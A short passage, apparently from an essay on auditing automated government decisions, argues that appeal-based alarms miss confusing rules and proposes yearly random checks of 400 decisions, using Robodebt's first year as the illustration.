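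An alarm based on appeals will still miss rules so confusing that nobody appeals. An agency could catch these by having independent staff check 400 randomly chosen decisions against original documents each year. If 40% of them were wrong, the error rate across all decisions would almost certainly be between 35% and 45%, regardless of who had appealed. In Robodebt's first year, this check would have meant asking employers for 400 sets of payslips.
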